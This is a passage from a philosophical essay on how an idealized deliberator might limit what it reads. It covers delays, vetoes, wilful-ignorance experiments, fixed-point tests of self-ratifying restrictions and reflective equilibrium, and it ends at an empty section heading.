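*Ulysses Unbound* contains an old example of a permanent ban. Spinoza, citing the Book of Daniel, observed that the kings of Persia could not repeal their own laws. There, officials persuade King Darius to sign a decree that, for thirty days, condemns anyone who prays to a god or man other than the king. They use it against Daniel, whom Darius admires. Darius spends the day trying to save him, but he can't repeal the decree and has to send him to the lions. The rule that protected the law from a king's whims also stopped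 Darius from correcting an obvious mistake.

A delay is most useful against temptations that come and go. A deliberator with an independent 5% chance of giving in at each of fifty steps has about a 92% chance of reading the novel. If it has to make the same request at three steps in a row, the chance falls to about 0.6%. A steady desire to read the novel would still satisfy this rule, as it arguably should. But waiting may also make the deliberator less responsive to arguments, because its attachment to its principles may grow each time it brings its beliefs into balance.

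Requiring several selves to consent protects against one self's bad judgement. Suppose three copies judge each request independently, and each has a 20% chance of approving a harmful item and a 20% chance of refusing a good one. If all three must agree, they approve a harmful item only 0.8% of the time, but they block a good one about 49% of the time. Under majority rule, each error happens about 10% of the time. But copies of one person are likely to share blind spots, so the protection may be much weaker than these figures suggest. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a minority should be able to prevent amendments to the American constitution, and a veto raises the same question.

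An expiry date removes the need to persuade anyone that a ban was wrong. But a ban on the novel that expires at step ten will end whether or not the deliberator has read the report by then. It would be safer to tie the end of the ban to an event, such as finishing the report, which would give the altruist a simple version of repeal on stated grounds.

The Russian nobleman could have used stated grounds too. His wife has promised never to consent, so requiring her consent has the same effect as a permanent ban. He could instead have asked her to consent only if he could show that the gift would harm the peasants. She could then have responded to the news about the moneylenders, but not to a good reason he had failed to think of at twenty.

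He could also have used a more general condition, such as "only if I have learned something new". Verbeek draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that plans should resist reconsideration unless new information comes up. This condition works well for a plan to go home after work, but not for the novel. The novel's story and arguments are new information to its readers, so someone who became an egoist by reading it would easily meet the condition. A rule that he must finish the report first avoids this problem, because reading the novel doesn't bring him any closer to finishing the report.

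### An agent that deceives itself

Carlsmith describes an agent that goes further than banning a book. It cares very little about the truth and, given the chance, deliberately modifies itself to stop inquiring and lock in false beliefs. He asks whether we should still make this agent's idealized self learn the whole picture before it decides whether to deceive itself.

If deliberators set their own limits on what they learn, it is hard to see why this one should have to learn anything. Forcing it to learn would impose a concern for truth that it does not share. But if nobody intervenes, a process that ends once values are stable would accept the verdict of an agent that has blocked itself from learning the facts.

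Self-deception is also harder to undo than a ban. Someone who bans herself from reading a novel knows there is a novel she has not read and may later wonder about it. If she instead makes herself believe the novel does not exist, she has nothing to reconsider. A designer could let deliberators refuse any information they like but forbid them to erase the record of what they refused. That rule would have to be part of the first restriction, and this agent would presumably object to it.

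A better argument for making the agent learn the facts first does not assume that truth is valuable for its own sake. Suppose a woman learns that her late father informed on his neighbours, and she erases the memory so that she can go on admiring him. Her deliberator, like Railton's adviser, can know what the father did and still want the actual woman to believe that he was kind. Self-deception would make the deliberator's advice worse, because it might recommend an expensive memorial to a man it would not want to honour if it knew the facts. The agent that Carlsmith describes might still refuse to learn them, but it would not have to do so to keep its actual counterpart comfortably deceived.

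### How firmly to hold a conviction

People also protect their values in less drastic ways. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor distinguishes conservative from open-minded strategies for reflection. Someone with a conservative strategy guards certain opinions, which Gloor calls convictions, against drift. At the extreme, they have made up their mind about everything and gain nothing from further reflection. Someone with an open-minded strategy tries to learn as much as possible without favouring any view, and puts off forming convictions. Most people are somewhere in between, and the same person may be conservative about whether to help others and open-minded about how to compare populations of different sizes.

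Gloor thinks neither extreme suits most people. The case against extreme conservatism is that people often don't understand their options well enough to stop learning. Many intelligent and apparently decent people in the past failed to notice moral catastrophes around them, and we have no obvious reason to think we have noticed all of ours. New science or philosophy might also show that we had framed a question badly. Gloor takes it as a better sign if someone can explain rival views so well that supporters of those views would mistake that person for one of their own.

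An extremely open-minded person has to become more conservative eventually, or they will never reach a verdict. Gloor doubts that learning more will make the right answer obvious, because he thinks there are several defensible ways to make an idea like "doing good" precise, and more information may leave a person with the same choice between them. Any choice may always feel a bit arbitrary, and people who wait for that feeling to go away get no practice at forming convictions, which can make them feel even less ready.

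Open-minded reflection can also change people without argument. In Gloor's comfortable mansion, the outside world is on pause, so nobody needs rescuing from poverty and no disaster needs preventing. He suggests that a person there may be less likely to build their life around urgent problems, but leaves open whether this would be good or bad. The altruist might reasonably worry that his concern for famine victims would fade there, much as the young Russian worried about inheriting his estates. Gloor accepts that people may have good reason to form a conviction early if they distrust their ability to resist unwanted drift and the view feels too important to risk.

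Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could form such a conviction. He said a persuasive argument might change his mind tomorrow, whatever he decided today. The only protection he could think of was to fix a belief in place or stop himself from hearing arguments against it, and he thought this could damage his whole system of beliefs. Gloor replied that he meant something much weaker. In his sense, a person with a conviction is very confident that they won't change their mind, but may still do so through a process they endorse.

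To illustrate the difference, he imagined joining a community where liking beetroot was cool, and coming to like it under peer pressure. He wouldn't much mind that change, but he would mind if peer pressure changed his moral convictions. On this account, a conviction works like a ban with stated grounds for repeal. The altruist can give up some of his altruism if he finds a good argument for doing so, but he has reason to reconsider if the change came only from the company he kept.

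This also suggests that a deliberator should start out strict about what it reads and tentative about what it values, because at first it knows little about either persuasion or its options. As it learns more, it can relax its restrictions and commit more firmly to its values. If it commits first, it may use its restrictions mainly to avoid finding out that it was wrong.

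## What people do when they choose what not to know

Real people avoid finding out that they are wrong, and psychologists and economists have measured how often. Most of their experiments concern wilful ignorance, which means avoiding easily available information about how one's actions affect others. An idealized deliberator starts out with a real person's motives, so these experiments give some idea of how it might use its freedom to restrict what it learns. It might protect its values, as the altruist does when he puts off the egoist novel. It might also try to avoid acting on them. For example, the altruist could ban the famine history because he suspects that reading it would oblige him to give more.

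### A free button

In the best-known experiment, from *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), one person chose between two options that determined how much they and an anonymous stranger earned. There were two possible sets of earnings for the stranger.

| Option | Chooser gets | Stranger gets if interests conflict | Stranger gets if interests coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
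| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann 2013) reports an experiment in which people chose between options A and B, which affected their own payoff and a stranger's. In one version, their interests conflicted with the stranger's, and choosing B cost them $1 but gave the stranger $4 more. In the other, their interests did not conflict. Among people who knew there was a conflict, 74% chose B. Others knew only their own payoffs and that the two versions were equally likely, but they could click a button to find out for free which version applied. Of this second group, 44% did not click, and 86% of those chose A. Only 25% of those who clicked and discovered a conflict chose A. Among everyone in the second group whose interests conflicted with the stranger's, whether or not they clicked, 37% chose B, half the share among people who knew from the start.

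Someone who only wanted a fair division should have clicked, since by Good's argument free information could only help them get one. Spiekermann concludes that preferences about how money is divided can't explain the results on their own.

Not clicking works well as an excuse because the choice that follows looks reasonable. If the chooser doesn't know which version applies, each option gives the stranger $3 on average, so taking the extra dollar seems harmless. But a chooser who clicks and then picks whichever option gives the stranger $5 earns only 50 cents less on average ($5.50 instead of $6), while the stranger gets $2 more ($5 instead of $3). Similarly, in a step-by-step scheme, an altruist who has banned the famine history might weigh everything else very carefully, and an observer who checked only those later steps would find nothing wrong.

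Spiekermann and a co-author have proposed a more charitable interpretation. Some people may think that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. If so, those who did not click lived up to their own standards. But if a duty applies only to people who know about it, anyone who can choose not to know can largely avoid it. Spiekermann thinks people ought to find out relevant facts when doing so is easy and would help them act better. An altruist who promised to help any famine victims he heard of, and then avoided all news of famines, would struggle to convince anyone that he had kept his values.

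### Excuses and inattention

People might leave a button unclicked because clicking takes a little effort, or because they want to get their money and go. Larson and Capra (2009) tested this with 54 students, half of whom made choices, in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment with the same main title as the original paper. They replaced the button with two folders, only one of which revealed the stranger's payoffs, so that looking and not looking took the same effort. The experimenters also could not tell who had chosen what. Of the students offered the folders, 53% opened the one that kept them ignorant, and all of these students took option A. When interests conflicted, 22% of choices were generous, compared with 78% among students who knew the payoffs from the start. The sample was very small, but the result makes it unlikely that the effort of clicking explains the original finding.

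*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of many such experiments, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. Forty percent of people avoided the information, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid it than when the experimenters told them the consequences. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Linh Vu reports 22 research projects and a fall in generous choices from 55% to 39%.

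Vu and her colleagues tested whether the ignorance was deliberate by looking at the people who had asked for the information. These people were about 7 percentage points more generous than people who had no choice about knowing. If distraction or confusion were the only reason for skipping the information, generous and selfish people would skip it equally often, and those who asked for it would be just as generous as those who had no choice.

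So inattention can't be the whole explanation, but it is harder to say how much of the rest is excuse-seeking. Suppose that 100 people can choose whether to look, and that all these averages apply to them. About 60 look, and 62% of those, or 37 people, choose generously. If someone had told all 100 the consequences, 55 would have chosen generously. So about 18 of the 40 who did not look would have been generous if they had known, and the other 22 would have been selfish anyway. The 22 may not want an excuse, since they have no use for the information, and their lack of interest could by itself produce the 7-point difference. The 18 might be escaping their values, although some may just have been careless. This calculation is rough, since it mixes averages from different sets of studies and assumes that asking for information doesn't itself make people more generous.

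Some studies provide more direct evidence of excuse-seeking. *Why do we engage in wilful ignorance?* (Reynolds, 2023) describes experiments in which 20% to 40% of people said they would pay to stay ignorant of harm to others, which is hard to attribute to inattention. In two other studies, researchers offered people more information only after they had revealed how altruistic they were. They could no longer pretend that they would have been generous if they had known, and 80% were willing to find out.

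The amount of ignorance also varies with the details of the experiment. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, reviewed 14 of the published studies and found rates between 16% and 73%. Across the 14 studies, 1,492 of 3,332 people stayed ignorant, or 45%, which is very close to the original result. Time pressure makes people more likely to stay ignorant. Far fewer people stay ignorant when they are shown the information unless they decline it. In one study, fewer people also stayed ignorant when the decision about information was on a separate screen from the decision about money. Some researchers found no effect at all, for instance with Norwegian participants. Grossman and Hua think that inattention, limited memory and short-sighted reasoning may account for a sizeable part of the ignorance. A good deal of it still seems to be motivated, but 40% is probably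 too high an estimate of how many people want an excuse.

### Ignorance that protects

In *Homo Ignorans* (2016), the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel argue that deliberate ignorance can also be useful, for instance by helping people judge impartially. Many orchestras hold auditions behind a screen so that the jury can hear the players but not see them. The jurors value good playing and know that a player's sex or appearance might sway them. Their ignorance makes it easier to act on their values, and they give up nothing they have reason to want.

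Other people want to protect their feelings. For *Cassandra's Regret* (2017), Gerd Gigerenzer and Rocio Garcia-Retamero surveyed people in Germany and Spain. Large majorities did not want to know in advance about bad events, such as when their partner would die or whether their marriage would end in divorce. Many also preferred to wait for good news, such as the sex of an unborn child. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero attribute these answers to the regret people expect to feel if they find out. Most of this ignorance harms no one else, and it would be odd to call it an excuse. But avoiding distress or saving a surprise is a fairly weak reason for an idealized deliberator to refuse information, since its job is to work out what the actual person should value.

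The altruist's ban on the egoist novel is more like a behavior that Grossman and Hua mention briefly. In two studies, some people avoided information about payoffs to commit themselves to acting generously. For example, someone who means to share a sum of money might prefer not to know exactly how much they could gain by keeping it. Such cases are rare and often disappear after slight changes in framing or incentives.

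The experiments show that ordinary people will often pass up a free chance to learn the facts, even though many of them would act generously if they knew them. These results don't justify concluding that ignorance nearly always serves selfishness, because Dana, Weber and Kuang designed a game in which ignorance gives selfish people an excuse, and most later researchers used versions of it. An experimenter who offered people temptations they wanted to resist might well find more of them choosing ignorance to protect themselves.

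### What an idealized deliberator would inherit

An idealized deliberator has plenty of time and need not be easily distracted, so it should avoid less information than the people in these experiments. Any avoidance that remains deserves more suspicion, because haste and inattention can't explain it.

Defaults may still have some effect on an idealized deliberator. Grossman and Hua report that people readily overcome a default of ignorance when it no longer gives them an excuse for selfishness. This suggests that the default is useful to them because they can tell themselves that they merely left things as they were. A patient deliberator should not stay ignorant because clicking is a nuisance, but it could still use this excuse for a cautious first restriction that it never repealed. The designer could make this harder by requiring it to choose, for each delayed item, between reading it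 and continuing the delay. This would only reduce the problem, because some people, like Larson and Capra's students, stay ignorant even when they have to choose actively.

Social pressure may matter less. *What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three reasons why people behave more selfishly when their intentions are hard to tell: they worry less about their reputation, they think social norms permit more, and they expect to feel less guilt. Reputation does affect some people. In a newspaper experiment that Spiekermann describes, people divided either 1,000 or 3,000 euros with someone else. When they had 3,000 euros, 7.6% gave exactly 500 if the recipient would not learn the total, but only 2.6% did so if the recipient would. Giving 500 euros makes sense mainly as a way to pretend to have shared 1,000 equally.

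A deliberator working alone has no recipient to impress, but it can feel guilty, and it keeps its old beliefs about what norms permit. It still has an audience of sorts, because it reports its verdict to an actual person whose good opinion it may want. In Carlsmith's arrangement, a crowd of copies also watches it.

The deliberator can have a selfish motive even though it has nothing to spend, because its verdict applies to an actual person who has money and comforts to lose. If the altruist's deliberator reads the famine history and concludes that he should give away half his income, the actual altruist will have to pay. A deliberator that still identifies with him has much the same motive for not reading the history as someone who leaves the button alone.

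None of these percentages applies to an idealized deliberator, however. The experiments concern tasks that people performed only once, and the participants came overwhelmingly from Europe and the United States, as the popular science website Big Think points out. A deliberator makes many choices in a row. This could make matters worse, because each refusal to learn something may leave it less able to see what is wrong with the next. It could also help, because a pattern of refusals is harder to explain away than a single one.

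### Signs of a self-serving restriction

An observer has to judge the deliberator's motives by looking at what it chooses, not just by asking it. Spiekermann thinks that people often manipulate their own beliefs in this way unconsciously, so a self-serving deliberator may sincerely say that it is protecting itself.

A useful test of a restriction is whether the deliberator would impose it on someone with opposite views. An altruistic designer could check a default for bias in the same way. An altruist who postpones the egoist novel passes if he would have an egoist postpone a sentimental novel about charity. But if he bans the famine history because learning what his values require upsets him, the corresponding rule would let an egoist smoker, who cares only about his own welfare, avoid learning what smoking does to him. The altruist would probably call the smoker's choice foolish, but his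 own reason for the ban is no better.

It matters that the other person has opposite views. Spiekermann describes an experiment by the economist James Konow in which pairs of people each stuffed ten envelopes. Konow credited one member of each pair with 55 to 75 cents an envelope and the other with 25 to 45, and told them that the difference was arbitrary. The better-paid member divided the total and kept 59% on average. These better-paid members then divided money between two strangers in the same positions, with nothing to gain themselves. On average they still gave more to the better-paid stranger, whereas people who had only judged strangers favoured an equal split. Apparently some of those who had first divided their own money had talked themselves into a convenient standard and then applied it to others. An altruist who asks only whether another altruist should follow his rule could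 make the same mistake.

His guess about what an egoist would accept may be biased too. In an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez, which Spiekermann also describes, one person could propose an equal split of $10, a split of $8 to $2 in their own favour, or a coin toss between the two. The toss gives the proposer $6.50 on average. 81% of proposers considered it fair, and on average they estimated that 76% of recipients would agree, but only 51% did. A rule about reading can look as neutral as a coin toss, so it would be safer to put the altruist's restriction to a real or simulated egoist than to let him imagine the answer.

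An observer could also compare what the deliberator does with and without a personal stake. In the preprint *Wigglers and the Willing*, the same people divide money between themselves and someone else, between two other people, and in a situation where they can plausibly deny being selfish. The observer could tell one copy of the altruist that its verdict will guide him, and another that its verdict will guide a stranger with the same values. If the copy advising the stranger reads the famine history and the other copy bans it, the ban looks self-serving. Konow's results suggest making the copy that advises the stranger before the altruist has thought about what a demanding verdict would require him to give up. This would not remove a bias that he already had when the process began.

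The observer could also offer a substitute without the feature the deliberator objects to. If the altruist says that the famine history is too harrowing, the observer could give him the death toll and the cost of relief, without the photographs and personal stories. He should welcome these figures if he is protecting himself from distress, but he will probably object to them too if he wants to avoid the obligation to help. This works less well for the egoist novel, because its argument may be inseparable from the way it persuades.

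A pattern across several refusals is more informative than any single refusal. Suppose the deliberator has refused eight items, and that refusals unrelated to sacrifice would be as likely to spare the actual person a sacrifice as to demand one. The chance that all eight would spare him one is then about 0.4%. Banning the egoist novel counts as demanding a sacrifice, since it keeps the altruist committed to giving money away. But an altruist who is proud of his reputation for generosity might ban the novel to protect that reputation, so the observer needs to consider what he stands to lose besides money.

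A list of refusals will also miss texts that the deliberator opens but barely reads. In *Willful inattention*, Orquin, Pittarello and colleagues use the title phrase for paying unusually little attention to relevant information because one wants to avoid it. The observer could check for this by asking the altruist to explain the famine history to someone who has not read it. But Orquin and colleagues warn that measures against such inattention may make people seek out less information, and that the reverse can happen too. If the altruist knows he will have to explain every text he opens, he may open fewer.

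## Checking whether a restriction would be chosen again

An observer can catch some self-serving restrictions by studying a deliberator's refusals. The deliberator can also check whether a restriction is self-ratifying, meaning that the deliberator would choose it again after reflecting while bound by it.

We can describe a restriction by the set S of items it lets the deliberator learn, and assume that the deliberator learns all of them. Let f(S) be the set of items that a deliberator who has learned everything in S would let a fresh copy of its original self learn. We ask about a fresh copy because the deliberator can't unlearn anything. S is self-ratifying when f(S) = S. This notation ignores the order in which items are learned, which matters a great deal for the egoist novel, so we also assume that anyone allowed to read both the novel and the report on persuasive fiction reads the report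 first.

### "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated"

Yudkowsky's formula for what an AI should aim at seems to include a requirement of this kind, since the AI is supposed to extrapolate people's wishes "as we wish that extrapolated". He explains that the AI should consider a person's desires only if the person would want them considered, and he calls this being consistent under reflection. On a fixed-point reading, a method of extrapolation passes only if the people it describes would choose that method again.

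The clause could also have a weaker meaning, that the AI should consult the person as he is now. Yudkowsky has the AI check whether Fred wants a desire included before it works out what Fred's extrapolated self would want an AI to do. Fred hates Steve but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, so the AI could leave out the hatred based on what Fred already thinks. This reading avoids circularity, but it makes Fred's present opinions about method final even when they are bad.

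The clause could also describe a sequence. The AI extrapolates people's wishes by some initial method, asks what method they would prefer, switches to that one and asks again. If the sequence stops, it stops at a fixed point, but it might loop instead. This reading is closest to how Yudkowsky describes the whole proposal, although he assigns the AI's power to replace its own procedure to a neighbouring clause, "interpreted as we wish that interpreted". He was still working out how to prevent an infinite recursion, since the AI would be forecasting a future that its own decisions would strongly affect.

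The sequence reading improves on the bare fixed-point reading because it determines which fixed point to use when there are several, but the answer then depends on the initial method. Yudkowsky left open whether different initial methods would lead to the same endpoint. He suggested that the AI could survey the possible endpoints to see whether one clearly stood out. If several were acceptable, he did not much mind which one people got. In a later comment, he said that in this case the AI should keep the acceptable options open and not try to choose between them.

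### One self-ratifying restriction, two or none

Suppose the menu contains only the report and the novel. The table shows what three invented deliberators would allow, depending on what they have read.

| Already read | Trusting deliberator allows | Wary deliberator allows | Regretful deliberator allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Report | Nothing | Report and novel |
| Report | Report and novel | Report and novel | Novel |
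| Novel | Report and novel | Report and novel | Report |
| Report and novel | Report and novel | Report and novel | Nothing |

Allowing both texts is the trusting deliberator's only self-ratifying restriction. If it starts with neither, it allows the report, then the novel as well, and then wants no further changes.

The wary deliberator has two restrictions that it would choose again. Before it has read anything, it distrusts all reading, so it bans reading and never finds a reason to change its mind. If a designer had let it read the report at the start, it would have gone on to allow the novel and stood by that decision. Both restrictions pass the test, so the one it keeps depends on where it starts. This counts against the idea that a cautious default is safe as long as the deliberator can repeal it, because the wary deliberator is free to repeal its ban at any time but never will.

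The regretful deliberator wants to read whatever it hasn't read and wishes it hadn't read whatever it has, so it has no self-ratifying restriction. Yudkowsky gives a similar example of what he calls muddle, in which someone wouldn't want a banana tomorrow if he got one, but would complain indignantly if he didn't get one.

Allowing intermediate choices sometimes helps. Suppose the regretful deliberator may read part of the novel, and that after reading a fraction x it would allow a fraction 1 − x. Reading half is then self-ratifying, because after reading half it would still allow half. More generally, if the fraction it would allow changes continuously with the fraction it has read, there is at least one such fixed point. But there is none if it would allow the whole book until it finishes the last page and only then regrets reading it. Even a fixed point may be a bad choice, since reading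 half a novel may be worse than reading all or none of it.

Real people may well be more like the wary deliberator than the regretful one, in that they could settle on any of several views. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes someone who values warmth in the world for its own sake. She learns that heat is just the disordered motion of particles, and when she pictures moving particles she feels no warmth. She could conclude that there was never any real warmth to care about and lose interest in it, or that the moving particles are the warmth she valued all along. She would be content with either conclusion and see no reason to go back, so she can't choose between them just by trying to be consistent.

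She has more options if her original value was vague. Suppose someone likes "heat" in food and has never distinguished hot soup from chilli. After learning the uncontroversial fact that temperature and spiciness are different, she might end up valuing one, the other, both or neither, and each outcome would be consistent.

### When learning more never makes the deliberator stricter

The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that f has a fixed point if learning more never makes the deliberator allow less, that is, if f(S) ⊆ f(T) whenever S ⊆ T. It also guarantees a smallest fixed point, contained in all the others, and a largest, containing all the others. The smallest is the most cautious self-ratifying restriction and the largest is the most permissive.

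The proof is short if the menu is finite. Start with the empty set ∅ and apply f repeatedly. Since ∅ is a subset of every set, ∅ ⊆ f(∅). Applying f to both sides gives f(∅) ⊆ f(f(∅)), and so on, so the sets never shrink. Because the menu is finite, they eventually stop growing, and the set at which they stop is a fixed point. If P is any other fixed point, then ∅ ⊆ P, so f(∅) ⊆ f(P) = P, and the same holds at every later step. The fixed point we reached is therefore contained in P, which makes it the smallest. To find the largest fixed point, start with the whole menu and apply f until the sets stop shrinking.

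For an infinite menu, the most permissive self-ratifying restriction is the union of all sets S for which S ⊆ f(S), meaning that someone who had read S would allow all of it again. The most cautious is the intersection of all sets S for which f(S) ⊆ S.

The theorem guarantees that there is a most cautious self-ratifying restriction, though it may be a foolish one. A designer could start by allowing nothing and let the deliberator relax the rules step by step, knowing that it would arrive at that restriction. The trusting deliberator would end up reading both texts, but the wary deliberator, which also satisfies the theorem's condition, would still read nothing.

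The condition itself is doubtful too, because one purpose of a step-by-step scheme is to let the deliberator become stricter as it learns. An altruist who knows nothing about persuasive fiction might allow any novel. After reading the report, he might decide to ban this one. Suppose he behaves as follows:

- f(nothing) = report and novel
- f(report) = report
- f(novel) = novel
- f(report and novel) = report and novel

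He becomes stricter after reading the report, so the theorem doesn't apply. He still has three self-ratifying restrictions, which is possible because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary for a fixed point. But none of the three is more cautious than both others. One allows only the report and another allows only the novel, and neither set contains the other. After reading only the novel, he is an egoist and would keep the report from a fresh copy of himself because it might spoil the novel's effect.

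A weaker result holds if learning more never leads the deliberator to allow something it would otherwise have excluded. In that case f reverses inclusion, so applying it twice preserves inclusion and satisfies the theorem's condition. The function f may still have no fixed point, but there will be a smallest set L and a largest set G with f(L) = G and f(G) = L, and any fixed point of f must contain L and be contained in G. Suppose the deliberator always allows the famine history, but allows the novel only if it hasn't already read the novel. Then L contains only the history, and G contains both books. The deliberator can safely allow the history, but whether to allow the novel remains unsettled.

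### A regress that settles on a number

Fixed points also give an answer to a regress about uncertain norms. Lipman's agent did not know how much to think before acting. In a 2021 paper, Philip Trammell considers someone who does not know which rule for acting under uncertainty is correct. She may also be unsure how to act given that doubt, how to handle this further doubt, and so on without end. Some philosophers conclude that it is pointless to ask how to act on uncertain norms. Trammell shows that the doubts can lead to a definite answer even if the person is not certain of the correct rule at any level.

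One of his examples fits the deliberator well. Suppose that, by its present values, an item is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and the deliberator gives equal credence to two rules for scoring it. An averaging rule scores the item at its expected value, 0.5. A cautious rule scores it halfway between the expected value and the worst case, at 0.25. The deliberator can then apply the same two rules to these scores. Their average is 0.375, and the point halfway between that and the lower score is 0.3125. The deliberator can repeat this process indefinitely.

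| Level | Score by the averaging rule | Score by the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.328 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The gap between the two scores shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, so both approach 1/3. If the alternative were an item certain to be worth 1/3, the two items would be exactly tied in the limit. But at every finite level, the averaging rule puts the uncertain item slightly ahead and the cautious rule puts it slightly behind, so the deliberator would need a proof about the limit to establish the tie.

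Trammell's main theorem is that every option ends up with exactly one final score if several conditions hold. The person must give credence to only finitely many rules, and each rule must score every option in every situation on a common scale. The rules must be continuous, so that small changes in the scores they start from produce only small changes in the scores they give. The correct rule must be the same at every level. Finally, if an option's possible scores at some level differ, its final score must lie strictly between the lowest and the highest, which Trammell calls the Dominance Principle.

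If the rules are not continuous, or the correct rule varies between levels, the range of scores might stop shrinking before it reaches a single point. Trammell then continues through levels numbered by infinite ordinals, as Lipman did. If each level has finitely many complete rules and the Dominance Principle holds, the range must still shrink to a single point eventually, because a range of real numbers can't keep getting strictly smaller through uncountably many levels.

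The Dominance Principle excludes some rules that people take seriously, such as judging an option solely by its worst outcome. Trammell calls such rules stubborn, and even a little credence in one can have a huge effect. Suppose an item has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of being worth 0. The deliberator gives 99% credence to the averaging rule and 1% to the worst-case rule. The averaging rule scores the item at 0.99 on the first level, 0.9801 on the second and 0.99ⁿ on the nth. By level 917 the score is below 0.0001, and in the limit it is 0. The deliberator would therefore prefer an item certain to be worth 0.0001, which Trammell finds deeply counterintuitive. If the deliberator also gave some credence to judging by the best outcome, the range of scores would never shrink.

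Trammell's argument allows stubborn rules at most levels, as long as levels without them keep recurring. But he admits he can't fully rule out stubborn rules, and that people may rarely be certain of the principles his results require. So the regress ends only for someone who already accepts the Dominance Principle or a similar principle without checking it further.

The theorem helps less with restrictions than with scores. Two scores have a midpoint, but there may be no sensible midpoint between reading a novel and banning it. Trammell's agent also keeps the same credences throughout, whereas the novel might change how much credence the altruist gives to each rule. Even a definite answer may not be a good one, because it still depends on the altruist's initial opinions. If she gave the averaging rule 90% credence at every level, she would end at about 0.45 instead of 1/3.

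### Brainwashing that ratifies itself

Carlsmith thinks that self-ratification is too easy to achieve. Someone whose values are changed by a process will probably be glad of it, because it led him to pursue what he now thinks is worth pursuing. A technique that turned a person into a paperclip maximizer could also make him describe it as the moment he saw the light. Many processes could therefore pass the test while producing very different verdicts, and passing would be little evidence that a verdict is connected to anything the person cared about before the process. The egoist who would give a fresh copy only the novel is one example.

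The test excludes a drug that leaves people wishing they had never tried it, because they would keep it from a fresh copy. The bliss machine passes, because its users would want a fresh copy to try it. The test therefore catches corruption when people keep enough of their old values to object to it, but misses the worse kind that removes those values. It can also reject information that a person is better off having. Someone might wish she had never learned about a massacre in her town's history and still judge her neighbours more wisely for knowing about it.

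One repair is to require approval at the start as well as at the end. Arbital's argument about warmth does this by starting from the intuitions of a confused person who has not settled on any theory, and then requiring that she would still accept the conclusion after adopting it. The Arbital article grants that one could call this circular, but adds that one could equally well call it self-consistent. With this repair, the altruist in the novel could reject in advance a change that his converted self would welcome. But a cult member could also reject anything that might lead him out of the cult.

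Asking each successive self to approve only the next step would give the starting self less power, but small steps can add up. If every self accepts any change of up to 0.1 in its altruism, twelve changes of 0.05 will lower altruism from 0.8 to 0.2 without any self objecting. It would be safer to show the starting self the whole path from time to time and treat its objections as a reason to look again instead of as a veto.

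The deliberator could also consult versions of itself that had reflected under other restrictions. In the wary deliberator's case, the versions that have read the report, the novel or both would all allow both texts, and only the version that has read neither would allow neither. This favours the more permissive restriction, but the result depends on which versions are consulted. If a designer included a hundred copies that had just come out of the bliss machine, a large majority would favour the bliss machine.

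It would also help to preserve the deliberator's original feelings. The Arbital article suggests that people may be lucky that they can't rewrite their own minds. Someone who has convinced herself that she ought not to care about warmth still has her old feelings, and may one day abandon that belief. An idealized deliberator that edited its feelings to match its conclusions would lose this chance, so a designer might forbid such edits until the end or keep an unedited copy.

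All these repairs give some authority to the initial self and some to later selves. Carlsmith asks which mix is right and why, but he does not find a principled answer.

### Fitting the judgments one started with

Reflective equilibrium is an older attempt at such a mix. It goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who argued in 1955 that we justify particular inferences by showing that they follow valid rules, and justify the rules by showing that they fit the inferences we accept. The encyclopedia article *Reflective Equilibrium* recounts his concession that this "looks flagrantly circular". He thought the circle was virtuous because we amend a rule if it would commit us to an inference we can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend.

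John Rawls brought the method to ethics in 1971. A person starts with considered judgments, the moral judgments she makes when calm, well informed and trying to decide correctly. She then looks for principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she may change either, and Rawls insisted that "even the judgments we take provisionally as fixed points are liable to revision." *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) gives an example from Rawls. The principle that whatever the majority wants is just may seem plausible, but it conflicts with the judgment that everyone has a right to freedom of conscience, so Rawls revises the principle.

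In 1979 Norman Daniels distinguished a narrow version of the method, which covers only judgments and principles, from a wide version. The wide version adds background theories, such as theories about human psychology and how societies work. Daniels wanted these theories to have support largely independent of the moral judgments they help to assess, so that a person could not just choose psychological theories that fit her moral views.

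The altruist's considered judgments might include that famine victims matter and that nobody should trust a conviction that came from a drug. His restriction is a principle about what to learn, and the background theories include what is known about persuasive fiction. To be in wide reflective equilibrium, the restriction has to fit these judgments and theories, not just be one he would choose again.

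This requires more than self-ratification because it gives his starting judgments some weight. Baumberger and Brun argue that a position in reflective equilibrium must be coherent and must balance the pull to keep the commitments a person began with against the pull to revise them to serve the aims of inquiry. Enough of the resulting commitments must also have some credibility apart from their coherence. An altruist who read the novel unprepared and became an egoist may have coherent views, but he has given up most of the judgments he started with. He needs to explain why they were mistaken, and the fact that he has now read the novel doesn't explain that.

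The method also lets him reject a procedure because of its results. Suppose the altruist can see that a reading plan would leave him not caring about famine victims at all. He may take this as evidence against the plan, even if every step in it looks reasonable. Or he may decide that the plan is sound and that he had cared too much. The method doesn't settle which conclusion is right, which is a weakness if he hoped for a procedure that would decide for him. But it does keep his rules about what to learn open to criticism.

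By this standard, the wary deliberator can no longer settle for reading nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls's wide method requires a person to consider every plausible way of organizing her judgments, "together with all relevant philosophical arguments". A deliberator that has read nothing hasn't done this, and neither has one that has permanently banned the novel, if the novel contains a serious argument for egoism. The wide method therefore counts against restrictions in general. The altruist can reduce this conflict by hearing the argument under safeguards, for instance by reading the report first. This is another reason to prefer a delay to a ban.

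### When the starting judgments are bad

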